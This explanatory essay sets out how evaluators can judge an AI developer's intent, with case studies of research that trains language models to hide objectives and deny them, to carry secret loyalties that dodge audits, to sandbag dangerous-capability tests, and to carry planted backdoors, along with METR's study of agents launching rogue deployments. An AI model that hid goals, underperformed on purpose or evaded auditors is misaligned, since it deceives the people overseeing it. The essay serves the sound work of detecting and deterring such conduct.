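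### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers announced that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company gave only one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR. It told him this only orally and did not specify what he had done. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor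 what its AI agents think.

Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any and said the reasons given for the dismissals were pretexts. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said the message to remaining staff was that they could be dismissed next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

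OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust was significant and went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. It gave no details of the violations, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

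Both accounts could be true. If Korbak sent METR something that OpenAI considered off limits, OpenAI could call it a policy violation and he could call it part of his job. The dispute would then be about what he had permission to share, and whether OpenAI would have fired him over the same message if he had never criticised the company.

To help answer this, the evaluator would want records of when OpenAI opened its investigation and what prompted it. An inquiry that began with an automatic security alert would look different from one that began the day after an argument about monitoring. The evaluator would also want the text of the policy at the time, any instructions the company gave Korbak about METR, and records of how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. If it had only warned them, its explanation would be much weaker.

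METR presumably has its own copies of the messages it exchanged with Korbak, so OpenAI can't stop METR from examining them, although a confidentiality agreement might stop METR from publishing what it finds. But METR would be a poor judge because the dispute is partly about its own dealings with OpenAI. It could ask both sides to let a third party read the messages.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make its staff less useful as sources. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the simplest precaution is to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing the rules for what staff may tell evaluators. Until then, evaluators at OpenAI should expect guarded interviews, rely more on records, and ask for written permission covering named topics before questioning anyone.

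## Testing models for signs of the developer's choices

An evaluator can also test the model itself, because training leaves traces that the developer may not know how to remove. These traces could point to three kinds of choice:

- Someone trained the model to pursue an aim that the company does not disclose, such as favouring its founder.
- The developer made the model do worse on tests of dangerous abilities than it otherwise would, so that it appears to stay below a threshold.
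- The developer gave the evaluator a different version from the one its customers use.

A test can show what a model does, but usually not whether anyone at the company wanted it to do that. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, the best-known case of a product built to cheat a test, shows where evidence of intent can come from.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold more than half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test. The pollution controls worked fully only during the test, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found in 2014 that emissions were much higher on ordinary roads than in the laboratory. For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems were to blame. It admitted using the software in September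 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

The road tests showed that there was a gap, and the software showed that the cars detected when they were being tested, but the evidence about who wanted this came from inside the company. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and accepted a statement of facts from the US Department of Justice. According to the statement, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and sell well, so they had engineers design the software. Some engineers objected, and a manager told them to continue and not get caught. Years later, when parts began to fail, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They responded by making the software better at detecting a test, which is very hard to explain as an accident.

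Even Volkswagen's guilty plea did not settle what its most senior people knew. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, denied wrongdoing, and a German court halted his trial because of his health.

AI evaluators have a harder job than the car regulators did. An engineer can read a car's software and find the instructions that apply only during a test, but a neural network contains no such instructions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also cites evidence that leading models can behave differently under evaluation, which may happen without anyone planning it. A difference between behavior in testing and in use is therefore weaker evidence of the developer's intent for a model than for a car.

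### Finding a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an aim that a developer had deliberately trained into a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they chose the aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users. They trained it in as follows:

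1. They trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed quirks of reward models. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish.
2. They trained it to act on most of these quirks but held a few back. The model later acted on those as well, which suggests that it had picked up the general aim and not just a list of habits.
3. They trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

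Four teams that knew nothing about this training then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included unusual prompts that got the model to reveal more than it normally would, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable features.

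Since only one team had limited access, its failure might have been partly bad luck. The game also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives some further evidence from an AI agent that played the same game many times. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many runs. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used the game to develop it.

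Some of the original methods worked poorly on a replication. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Marks and colleagues had learned something about the quirks from 1.2% of attempts to make their model write the user's next message, and from 11.4% of attempts to make it describe the assistant in the third person. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the model was trained to conceal the quirks. *Diff Mining* (2026) did better on the rebuilt model by comparing its scores for possible next words before and after extra training. Words connected to at least a third of the 52 quirks showed up in the comparison, including "chocolate". To use this method, an evaluator needs an earlier version of the model as well as the current one.

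*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of tools so far, testing 13 sets of tools on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools for looking inside the model did worse than the best tool, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The gains from the best tools largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit.

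None of the 13 sets included a search of the training data. An evaluator looking for a hidden objective who can negotiate only one kind of deep access should therefore probably ask for the training data rather than the weights.

The data is also better evidence of intent than the model's behavior. Ordinary training can accidentally teach a model to exploit a reward model's quirks, so an evaluator who found chocolate in every recipe should first suspect an accident. But a collection of documents about imaginary quirks would have been written deliberately, and an evaluator who found one could ask who ordered it and why. The answer might still be innocent, as it was here, where the documents were part of an experiment.

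### Secret loyalties

A hidden objective is more worrying if it serves a particular person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model to favour one politician in harmful ways, but only in narrow circumstances. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that matched those circumstances. Five standard ways of questioning the models without examining their internals found nothing, even when the auditors knew the circumstances. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best result for any method was 17%. Forethought's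 *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists, as a research question, whether examining a model's internals would reveal such loyalties.

An evaluator of a developer has the advantage of being able to guess that a model's loyalty would most likely benefit the company, its founders, its main investors or perhaps its government. It can test for loyalty to each by name and repeat the tests with comparable people. When Lamerton and Roger did this with full knowledge of the loyalty, they got positive results 18% of the time for the politician the model was loyal to and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. Testing only one name would not have shown how many positive results to expect from a model with no loyalty to that person.

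Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations, and it picked out planted ones even when these made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely. At that share, a sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one planted conversation. But they also cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simpler kind of hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a million training documents included 250 planted ones, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about 97.5% of the time. The evaluator would do better to search for the names of likely beneficiaries.

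If a few hundred documents are enough to tamper with a model, someone other than the company may have planted them. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, insiders and terrorists among those who might do so. A single employee could have made the model loyal to the chief executive without the chief executive knowing.

A model can appear loyal to someone without anyone intending it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches what users noticed in July 2025 about Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own on some controversies. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, so it looked up what the company or Musk might think. The company then changed the model's instructions.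 Simon Willison, a programmer who investigated, thought there was a good chance the behaviour was unintended. An evaluator inside xAI could have checked whether anyone had rewarded such searches in training, and whether staff had noticed them before the launch.

### Weak results on purpose

A developer has a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities if it would have to delay a model that crossed a threshold. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model conceals what it can do. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a game to see whether evaluators could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those models.

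The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones, partly because the first team had given them harmless oddities such as too many double negatives. In a second round, the evaluators could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the benign ones too. In the end, the evaluators classified two of the five correctly.

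This is fairly helpful for measuring risk, because an evaluator with permission to train a model can get a more accurate score whether or not anyone cheated. It helps much less with judging intent, because a model can underperform for innocent reasons, as Taylor and colleagues describe. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or may train a model to stop refusing requests and get one that does them badly. The game was small and the first team was trying to cause false alarms, so the error rate in real evaluations could be very different. Still, three false accusations out of three are a good reason not to accuse a developer of rigging a test when the only evidence is the model's behaviour.

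### Checking that customers get the tested model

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote on models' answers. This version was tuned for conversation and came second, but Meta had released a different one. Meta's announcement mentioned the difference in the small print. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer, and the released version later ranked far lower.

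Researchers have developed ways to detect from outside whether a provider has switched models, mostly for customers who suspect it of saving money with a cheaper substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) supposes that a fraction ε of answers comes from the substitute, from 0 for an honest service to 1 for a complete switch. Smaller fractions are harder to detect. If ε is 5%, then 60 questions have a 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95% chance of reaching the substitute at least once, though the evaluator must still recognise its answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also spot test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Volkswagen's cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions only then.

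The evaluator needs something to compare the answers with. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* relies on a trusted copy of the model, and the test in *API-TAIL* (2026) requires the weights. *API-TAIL* also points out that honest providers choose their own settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words, and usually don't document them. A simple comparison can mistake different settings for a different model.

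An evaluator with access to the company's systems has an easier way to check that customers get the model it tested. It can compute a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the weights on randomly chosen machines that serve customers. But the safeguards can differ even when the weights match. Anthropic's contractors used its models without the biological-weapons filters for eleven months, which a hash of the weights would not have revealed. The evaluator therefore also has to check the filters and instructions for each group of users separately.

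The match may also not last. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the platform changed its algorithm without notice. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring between full audits, partly because a finding can become misleading within days.

### The bouncer problem

Evaluators may also ask an AI service to explain a decision. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved that a single explanation can never expose a false reason. They imagine a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and hides this by telling one man he can't come in wearing white shoes.

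In their model, a service receives an input x and returns a yes-or-no decision C(x). The input has two parts: *x_l*, the features the service can admit to using, and *x_d*, the features it wants to hide. If the service ignores *x_d*, changing *x_d* alone never changes the decision. A dishonest service can use *x_d* to decide, then find another rule, C′, that uses only *x_l* and gives the same decision for that input. It then presents C′ as the explanation without disclosing C.

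Such a rule always exists, because every rule that uses only the admissible features *x_l* and returns yes for this person has an exact opposite that returns no. Half of all such rules therefore give whichever answer the service needs. The explanation fits the person's case perfectly, so the person can't tell that it is false.

A single decision can't reveal that a service uses hidden features, but comparing two decisions can. If two people have identical admissible features and get different decisions, the service must be using something else. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that every service that uses hidden features has at least one such pair, but finding it can take many attempts. They trained 30 small neural networks on a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, then swapped features such as age and sex between customers. Swapping four features at once changed 4.25% of decisions, and swapping only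 the one that recorded sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They estimated that a user would need to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a mismatch. A simpler calculation that treats the pairs as independent gives about 107 and 1,700. Even the lower estimates mean a lot of work for one customer, and the service can limit how many questions each account may ask.

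Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their results, as researchers did when they used 43 accounts to study Uber's pricing. They also suggest cryptographic proofs that an explanation is genuine, though they knew of none in 2019. An evaluator with a copy of the model can run it directly with the suspicious features changed, as long as the evaluator knows which features to suspect. A mismatch still would not prove that anyone lied, because a network can pick up a forbidden feature from its training data and explanation software can be wrong.

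The proof is about software, but similar reasoning applies to a company's account of its own decisions. Suppose a developer says it held back a model because the model failed a safety test. The evaluator can't refute this by studying that decision alone, but it can look for another model that failed the same test and that the company released anyway. Companies seldom make two decisions this similar, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask what else differed.

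### Tracing a behaviour back to a decision

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that behaviour resembling a deliberately planted backdoor can come from malicious activity or from benign failures. The model may look the same in both cases. An evaluator who finds something suspicious therefore has to work back from the model to the people who trained it:

1. Test saved earlier versions of the model to find the stage of training at which the behaviour first appeared.
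2. Examine the data and scoring rules used at that stage, and find out who chose them.
3. Read the proposal for that stage and the messages of the people who approved it.
4. Find out when anyone at the company first noticed the behaviour, and what they did about it.

The same model could result from an accident, carelessness or a deliberate effort to lower its test score. Suppose that a model's score on a test of biological knowledge fell sharply after one stage of training. If the team set out to remove dangerous knowledge and checked carefully that it was gone, any that remained was probably left by accident. If nobody checked, the team was careless. If a manager had asked for a score below the threshold before the evaluators arrived, the low score was deliberate.

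A developer's response to a flaw often reveals the most about its intent. Even when the flaw is accidental, the developer chooses whether to fix it, disclose it, ignore it or make it harder to detect. Volkswagen's improvements to its test-detecting software were stronger evidence of intent than the gap between its cars' emissions in tests and on the road.

These steps require records the company may not keep and model versions it may not want to share. The contract should therefore require the company to preserve both and let the evaluator test the model versions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, so they could not have carried out even the first step.

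## Correcting for information the developer selected

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack at least knew there was a model they couldn't query. More often, an evaluator gets only genuine documents and can't see what the company left out. Selective disclosure, which means showing true information chosen so that the whole misleads, is harder to catch than lying because there is no false statement to find.

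Leaving out a few words can change the impression a report gives. METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much AI had sped up the company's work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this version described a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That matched Anthropic's best guess, since the central estimate in the private version was just below two and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

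An evaluator who suspects that the developer chose a file's contents selectively has to decide how much to discount the file. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the early 1980s, mostly as it arises between sellers and buyers.

### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news. The seller can withhold evidence but can't forge it, showing it costs nothing, and buyers know that the seller has it. Suppose that each developer has an internal safety score, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and wants outsiders to believe that its score is high:

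1. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that every developer has the average score, 50. Any developer with more than 50 would do better to publish.
2. Once those developers publish, the silent ones all have less than 50, so outsiders assume 25 for them. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain from publishing too.
3. Outsiders lower their estimate for the silent ones to 12.5, which draws out another group. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

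If what economists call unravelling worked perfectly, an evaluator could treat any refusal to share information as proof that the information was as bad as it could be, and developers, knowing this, would show everything.

Alan Mathios (2000) tested this theory by studying the fat content of salad dressings sold in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994. Before then, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattiest ones did not, as the theory predicts. But the fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels, so some shoppers had not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found the same mistake in a laboratory game in which one player could either reveal a number truthfully or withhold it. When the number was withheld, the other players guessed too high. A developer can therefore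 gain by withholding information if its audience is too trusting, and readers of a long and apparently frank report may be especially trusting.

### Why silence is sometimes innocent

Unravelling also stops if a company has an acceptable reason for saying nothing. Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as the profit a company loses when rivals learn its secrets. The cost is the same whether the news is good or bad.

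In the example above, suppose that a developer loses the equivalent of *c* points by publishing. Developers with scores below a threshold *t* stay silent, and outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average score of that group, *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well whether or not it publishes, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. If the loss is 20 points, developers with scores under 40 stay silent and outsiders assume they scored 20. If the loss is 50 points or more, nobody publishes, so outsiders can't infer anything about a developer's score from its silence.

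Ronald Dye (1985) considered a company that may not have the information and can't prove that it lacks it. Suppose that a developer has a score to report with probability *p*, and that outsiders can't tell whether it has one. A silent developer either has no score, in which case 50 is a fair guess, or has a score below the threshold. The threshold is where publishing and staying silent look equally good to outsiders:

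*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

If 90% of developers have a score, the threshold is about 24. It rises to about 41 if only half do, because a developer that withholds a poor score is then harder to distinguish from the many that have no score to report.

Both reasons for silence are common at AI companies, particularly Verrecchia's. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's October study in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought that explaining what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and so worsen the risks METR was worried about. If he is right, publication would do some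 harm to the public as well as to Anthropic, and a company with nothing to hide would make many of the same redactions.

However, how much disclosure harms a company depends on who sees the information. Rivals can read a published report, but not what an evaluator sees under a confidentiality agreement. A company therefore has less of an excuse for withholding a record from the evaluator than for redacting it from the public version. Anthropic did some of both. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's report that in a few cases the company did not provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, whose wide but predefined scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. These limits may well have been reasonable, since hackers can steal secrets from an evaluator. But METR can't tell readers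 whether information it never saw mattered, as it can for redacted text it has read.

The evaluator should also check whether releasing the record would cause the harm the developer claims. A description of a new training method is useful to rivals whether or not it makes the company look good. An email in which a manager asks for a weaker threshold before a launch is mostly useful to critics. Verrecchia's excuse for withholding requires a harm separate from the bad news itself, so it doesn't apply if the only harm would be that people thought worse of the company.

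In Dye's model, chance determines whether a company has information, but a developer can choose not to find out. An executive who expects an unwelcome answer can decline to commission an analysis and then truthfully tell the evaluator that none exists. The evaluator should therefore ask who proposed the analysis and who turned it down.

### Choosing which test to run

A company can also influence the conclusion while publishing every result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the outcome truthfully. Both the prosecutor and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor chooses one that incriminates every guilty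 defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, and the judge convicts them all because exactly half of them are guilty.

A developer could do the same with a review of its own conduct. Suppose that 20 in every 100 developers have a serious problem, such as executives who plan to drop a safety promise once it becomes expensive. An insurer will cover a developer only if the chance of such a problem is 10% or less. A perfect review would clear only the 80 sound developers. But each developer could commission a review that clears every sound developer and about 44% of the troubled ones. This review would clear about 89 developers, including about 9 with the problem, and the insurer would cover them all.

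The insurer is right about the odds, because 10% of the developers it covers do have the problem, but it has lost the chance to find out which ones. It needs a say in which test the developer runs, because neither reading the results more carefully nor requiring companies to publish everything would help.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor commits to one investigation and reports whatever it finds. A developer that runs several reviews privately and publishes the best one could do even better. For questions about intent, the developer often chooses which topics are reviewed. For example, a company that invites evaluators to check whether it followed its procedures will get a truthful and probably favourable answer, while nobody asks why it changed those procedures.

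### What a clean file is worth

The same 100 developers can show how much a clean file should reassure an evaluator. If the evaluator knows nothing else about a developer, there is a 20% chance that it has a serious problem.

First, suppose that the developer picks the records and nothing in them looks wrong. A sound developer can always assemble a clean file like this. A troubled one probably could too, but not every time, since a manager might overlook a revealing email or an honest employee might include it. Say that 20 of 100 developers are troubled, and that a troubled developer succeeds 80% of the time. Then 16 troubled developers and all 80 sound ones produce clean files, so the chance that a developer with a clean file is troubled is 16/96, or about 17%.

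Now suppose the evaluator draws the records at random. For a troubled developer, the 40-record sample described earlier would include at least one revealing record about 57% of the time, so the developer would pass about 43% of the time. On average, 8.6 of the 20 troubled developers would pass, along with the 80 sound ones, so about 10% of the developers that pass (8.6/88.6) would be troubled.

| What the evaluator has seen | Chance that a troubled developer would pass | Chance of a serious problem afterwards |
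| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | | 20% |
| A clean file that the developer assembled | 80% | 17% |
| A clean random sample of 40 records | 43% | 10% |
| A clean random sample of 124 records | 5% | 1% |

The developer's file could contain many more records than the evaluator's sample and still be weaker evidence. A second file wouldn't help much either. Even if the two files were independent, a second clean one would lower the chance only from 17% to about 14%, and whoever removed the awkward records from the first file will probably remove them from the second.

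The 80% is the least reliable number, because an evaluator has to guess how good a company is at hiding things. If a troubled developer could always produce a clean file, the chance of a problem would stay at 20% however much it handed over. The other figures assume that the evaluator samples from a complete list of records and recognises a revealing one. They also assume that nothing at a sound developer ever looks bad, although any large company has a few emails that would alarm an outsider.

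### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows how selection can enter an evaluation even when the evaluator is candid about it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust.

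METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. METR noted that some earlier arrangements had required it to submit reports for approval. It also assessed all four companies over the same month, from 16 February to 16 March, rather than around their launches, which made it harder for a company to pick a flattering moment.

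Any company could leave silently until it approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined in February, realised the findings would embarrass it and left, the public report could have looked the same. Readers can't treat an exit as bad news if they don't know it happened. A large developer that is missing from the report may have withdrawn, declined or never received an invitation.

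METR offered to let companies withdraw without public disclosure because it depends on good working relationships with them. The offer may have been worth making, since four companies joined a process with no precedent, and some might otherwise have stayed away. METR could reduce the information lost to readers by publishing how many companies started and how many finished. Companies might object that, with so few leading developers, readers would guess which one had left.

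METR's handling of redactions causes a different problem for anyone using the report to judge intent. METR marked individual redactions only where it thought they mattered to its conclusions about risk, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting them. It assured readers that, except where noted, nothing important to those conclusions was missing. However, the conclusions were about what AI agents could do. If a company removed an account of a manager ignoring an engineer's warning about monitoring, the omission might hardly change the assessment of risk from the agents, but it would matter a great deal to someone asking whether the company means its promises.

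METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Most careful editors would cut such claims, but claims about motive are nearly always open to dispute, so an evaluator of intent who followed the same rule might cut most of what it had learned. METR may therefore have seen something to criticise in a company's motives even if the report contains no such criticism.

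METR stands by its conclusions but has acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. By the October study, it had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, but it still wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

A rule about redactions doesn't cover material that a company never put in its report, so a company can follow the rule and still choose what the public sees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's argument relied heavily on non-public evidence that the company had only summarised, including a staff survey and internal tests. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

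### Meta's 2020 election studies

Social media researchers met similar problems several years earlier, under better terms than most AI evaluators get. Meta let outside academics study how its platforms affected the 2020 US election. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the team and chose its 15 other members. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics selected the questions and study designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say on the writing. Meta added in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it did not pay the academics.

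Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an independent observer throughout Meta's research partnership with academics on the 2020 US election. In *Independence by Permission*, published in *Science* in 2023, he wrote that he considered the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy. But as he discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he didn't think the project was a model for future work between companies and academics, because the researchers were independent only with Meta's permission.

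Wagner found that Meta had influenced the agenda without censoring anything. Its researchers expected the experiments that changed people's feeds to show no big effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said "you could read it as" an attempt to make small effects the headline and so weaken the case for regulation. Meta's researchers may also have wanted to start with the experiments because they were the cleanest studies. Either way, the first papers shaped the news coverage, and a true result can mislead when it is published a year before the results that qualify it.

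One of those first papers had a more serious problem. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) compared Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm sorts, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Users of the normal feed saw 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that the algorithm reduced people's exposure to misinformation.

But Meta had changed the normal feed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that during the experiment the company introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary emergency changes meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report them. In a separate dataset that Meta had provided, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by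 about 24% in the period when the changes could have had an effect. They concluded that the changes might account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent benefit.

If the 24% fall applied fully from 3 November, it covered 50 of the experiment's 90 days. Assuming people also looked at the same amount of content every day, the normal feed without the changes would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the other feed, instead of 41%. This figure is rough because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also say that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

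Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it did during the study, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The company and its research partners said that Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science* decided that no correction was necessary, though one of its editors was concerned about people citing the paper with another election approaching.

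The episode is weak evidence of Meta's intentions. The company had an obvious reason for the emergency changes unrelated to the study, and nobody has shown that it made them to influence the result. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a platform could deliberately make changes for that purpose if it knew researchers were watching. The academics had registered their plans before they began, but Meta didn't have to register changes to its feed. The public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures.

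An AI developer could behave better while evaluators are present, perhaps without meaning to deceive them. It might send more decisions to its safety team during the month of an evaluation, and an evaluator who saw only that month would overestimate the team's influence. The contract could require the developer to keep a dated log of any changes it makes to its models, safeguards and decision-making procedures during the evaluation. The evaluator should also examine the months before the developer knew about the evaluation.

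### Making omissions visible

An evaluator can limit selection by fixing its list of requests before seeing anything. For each explanation of a decision, the list would name the records that should exist if that explanation were true. The evaluator would date the list and leave a copy with someone outside both organisations. The developer then can't substitute more convenient records unnoticed, and readers can compare what the evaluator asked for with what it got. The list also makes it harder for an evaluator to keep searching until something looks bad.

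The company could use the evaluator's list of requests to prepare. To limit this, the evaluator could name the categories early, such as "messages among members of the release committee", and choose the exact weeks on the day. It will also need to add requests as it learns more, and should mark them as additions so that readers can tell them from the originals.

A public list that evaluators used with every developer would be better still, because no company could claim that a request was unusual or hostile. METR has begun something similar for risks from AI models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out the questions about companies' internal AI development on which METR thinks the public needs more evidence, and proposes how developers could work with METR to produce it. Nobody appears to have written an equivalent list for developers' decisions and motives.

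The evaluator should draw its own samples wherever a complete list of records exists. Otherwise, it can ask the company to state in writing that nothing relevant is missing. METR did this in 2025 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR had not checked the answers. Still, an executive who would leave an awkward document out of a folder may hesitate to sign a statement that it doesn't exist. A checklist also leaves less room for Dye's excuse, because the company has to state whether it has the information.

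A company's representations to an evaluator put more pressure on it if the public can read them. Answering a reader's question about METR's GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato said METR had redacted details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. But with those details redacted, outsiders who later learned something awkward about GPT-5 would struggle to tell whether it contradicted what OpenAI had told METR.

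Sato's list is a small example of a public log of refusals, which every evaluation could routinely publish. For each request the company turned down, the log would list the date, the kind of record, the company's stated reason and any substitute it offered. An entry might read: "Messages between the chief executive and the safety lead, 1 to 26 May. Refused as commercially sensitive. The company offered a written summary." Such an entry reveals no secrets, and the log would let readers see whether the refusals cluster around one decision.

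### When to hold a refusal against the company

Adverse inference means treating a refusal to show something as evidence that it is unfavourable. Courts use it cautiously. American federal judges can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. Private arbitrators are closer to an AI evaluator's position because their own power to force anyone to hand over documents is limited. Under the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many arbitrators follow, if a party fails to produce a document and doesn't satisfactorily explain why, the tribunal may infer that the document would hurt that party.

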